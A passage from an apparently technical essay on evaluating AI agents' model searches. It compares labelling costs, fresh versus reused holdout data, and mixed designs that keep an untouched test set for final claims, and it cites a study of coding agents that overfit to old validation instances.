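| Coding environments | $19.66 each | About $360,000 |
| Research mathematics questions | 57 a month | About 27 years |
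| Growth figures for one economy | 4 a year | About 4,600 years |

When new examples are very easy to generate, as in games and simulators, an agent can use them throughout its search. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs that play games, then tested the programs on hidden game instances. Left alone, the agents often kept checking their work on old instances. On one game, the agents chose to end 91 sessions, and in 65 of those the final check included no new instances.

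When the researchers replaced the validation instances partway through a session, the final programs' success on the hidden instances rose by 12.4 points. The researchers started twelve pairs of sessions and completed nine, and success rose in all nine. If the three missing pairs had all gone the other way, the result would be much less convincing. The gain may also be smaller when software hides the examples, because these agents could replay old instances as often as they liked. Still, this is direct evidence that fresh data can improve what an agent builds as well as how accurately a team measures it.

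When new data are slow to collect, a team can't use fresh data in every round. The 36 quarters in the forecasting study took nine years to accumulate. In the search by Aggarwal and colleagues, results from six AI models guided the agent and a seventh model served as the final test. To add another example, someone would have to run another AI model on all 107 tasks. If the data come from a finished clinical trial or a past event, the team can't collect more of the same kind and has to divide what it has.

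### Fresh data only for final claims

A mixed design uses a queried holdout for the search and an untouched test set for the final claim. If the queried holdout has 5,000 examples and the test set has 18,400, the design needs 23,400 labels, about a fifth of what the one-bit ladder needs for the same one-point margin. The final score's guarantee holds no matter how many queries the agent made or how detailed the answers were. Rationing is then useful only for keeping the agent from fitting noise in the queried holdout during the search.

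In exchange, the team gives up any guarantee about the intermediate models. Only at the end, after paying for all the computing, does it learn whether the search went wrong. The 18,400 labels are also enough to test only one finished model. If the team wants to choose among ten finalists on the same data, as AIRA2 does with its separate selection set, it needs about 30,000 labels.

The design helps even if nobody can collect more data. Suppose a team has 5,000 labels. If it puts all of them behind a one-bit ladder with 50 queries and seven improvements, the bound on the final model's error is 4.7 points. If it sets half aside at random and scores only the final model on that half, the bound is 2.7 points. A random split also guarantees that the two halves come from the same population. But the search has only 2,500 examples, so chance variation in its scores is about 40% larger, and the agent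 will miss more small improvements.

Such a reserve can't show whether the model will still work next year or in another hospital. Only data collected later or separately can test that, and a drop in the score on that data may come from the new conditions instead of overfitting. A team that also wants to check for overfitting therefore still needs the reserve.

When fresh labels are affordable but not free, a team can use each new set first for its final claim, then as the queried holdout in the next search, and finally as training data. Because that set has already contributed to a published score, the next search must start with a new reserve that nobody has queried. Renggli and colleagues' system and the Everlasting Database recycle used data in a similar way. With simple labels that take two seconds each, a team could test one finished model a month with about ten hours of labelling.
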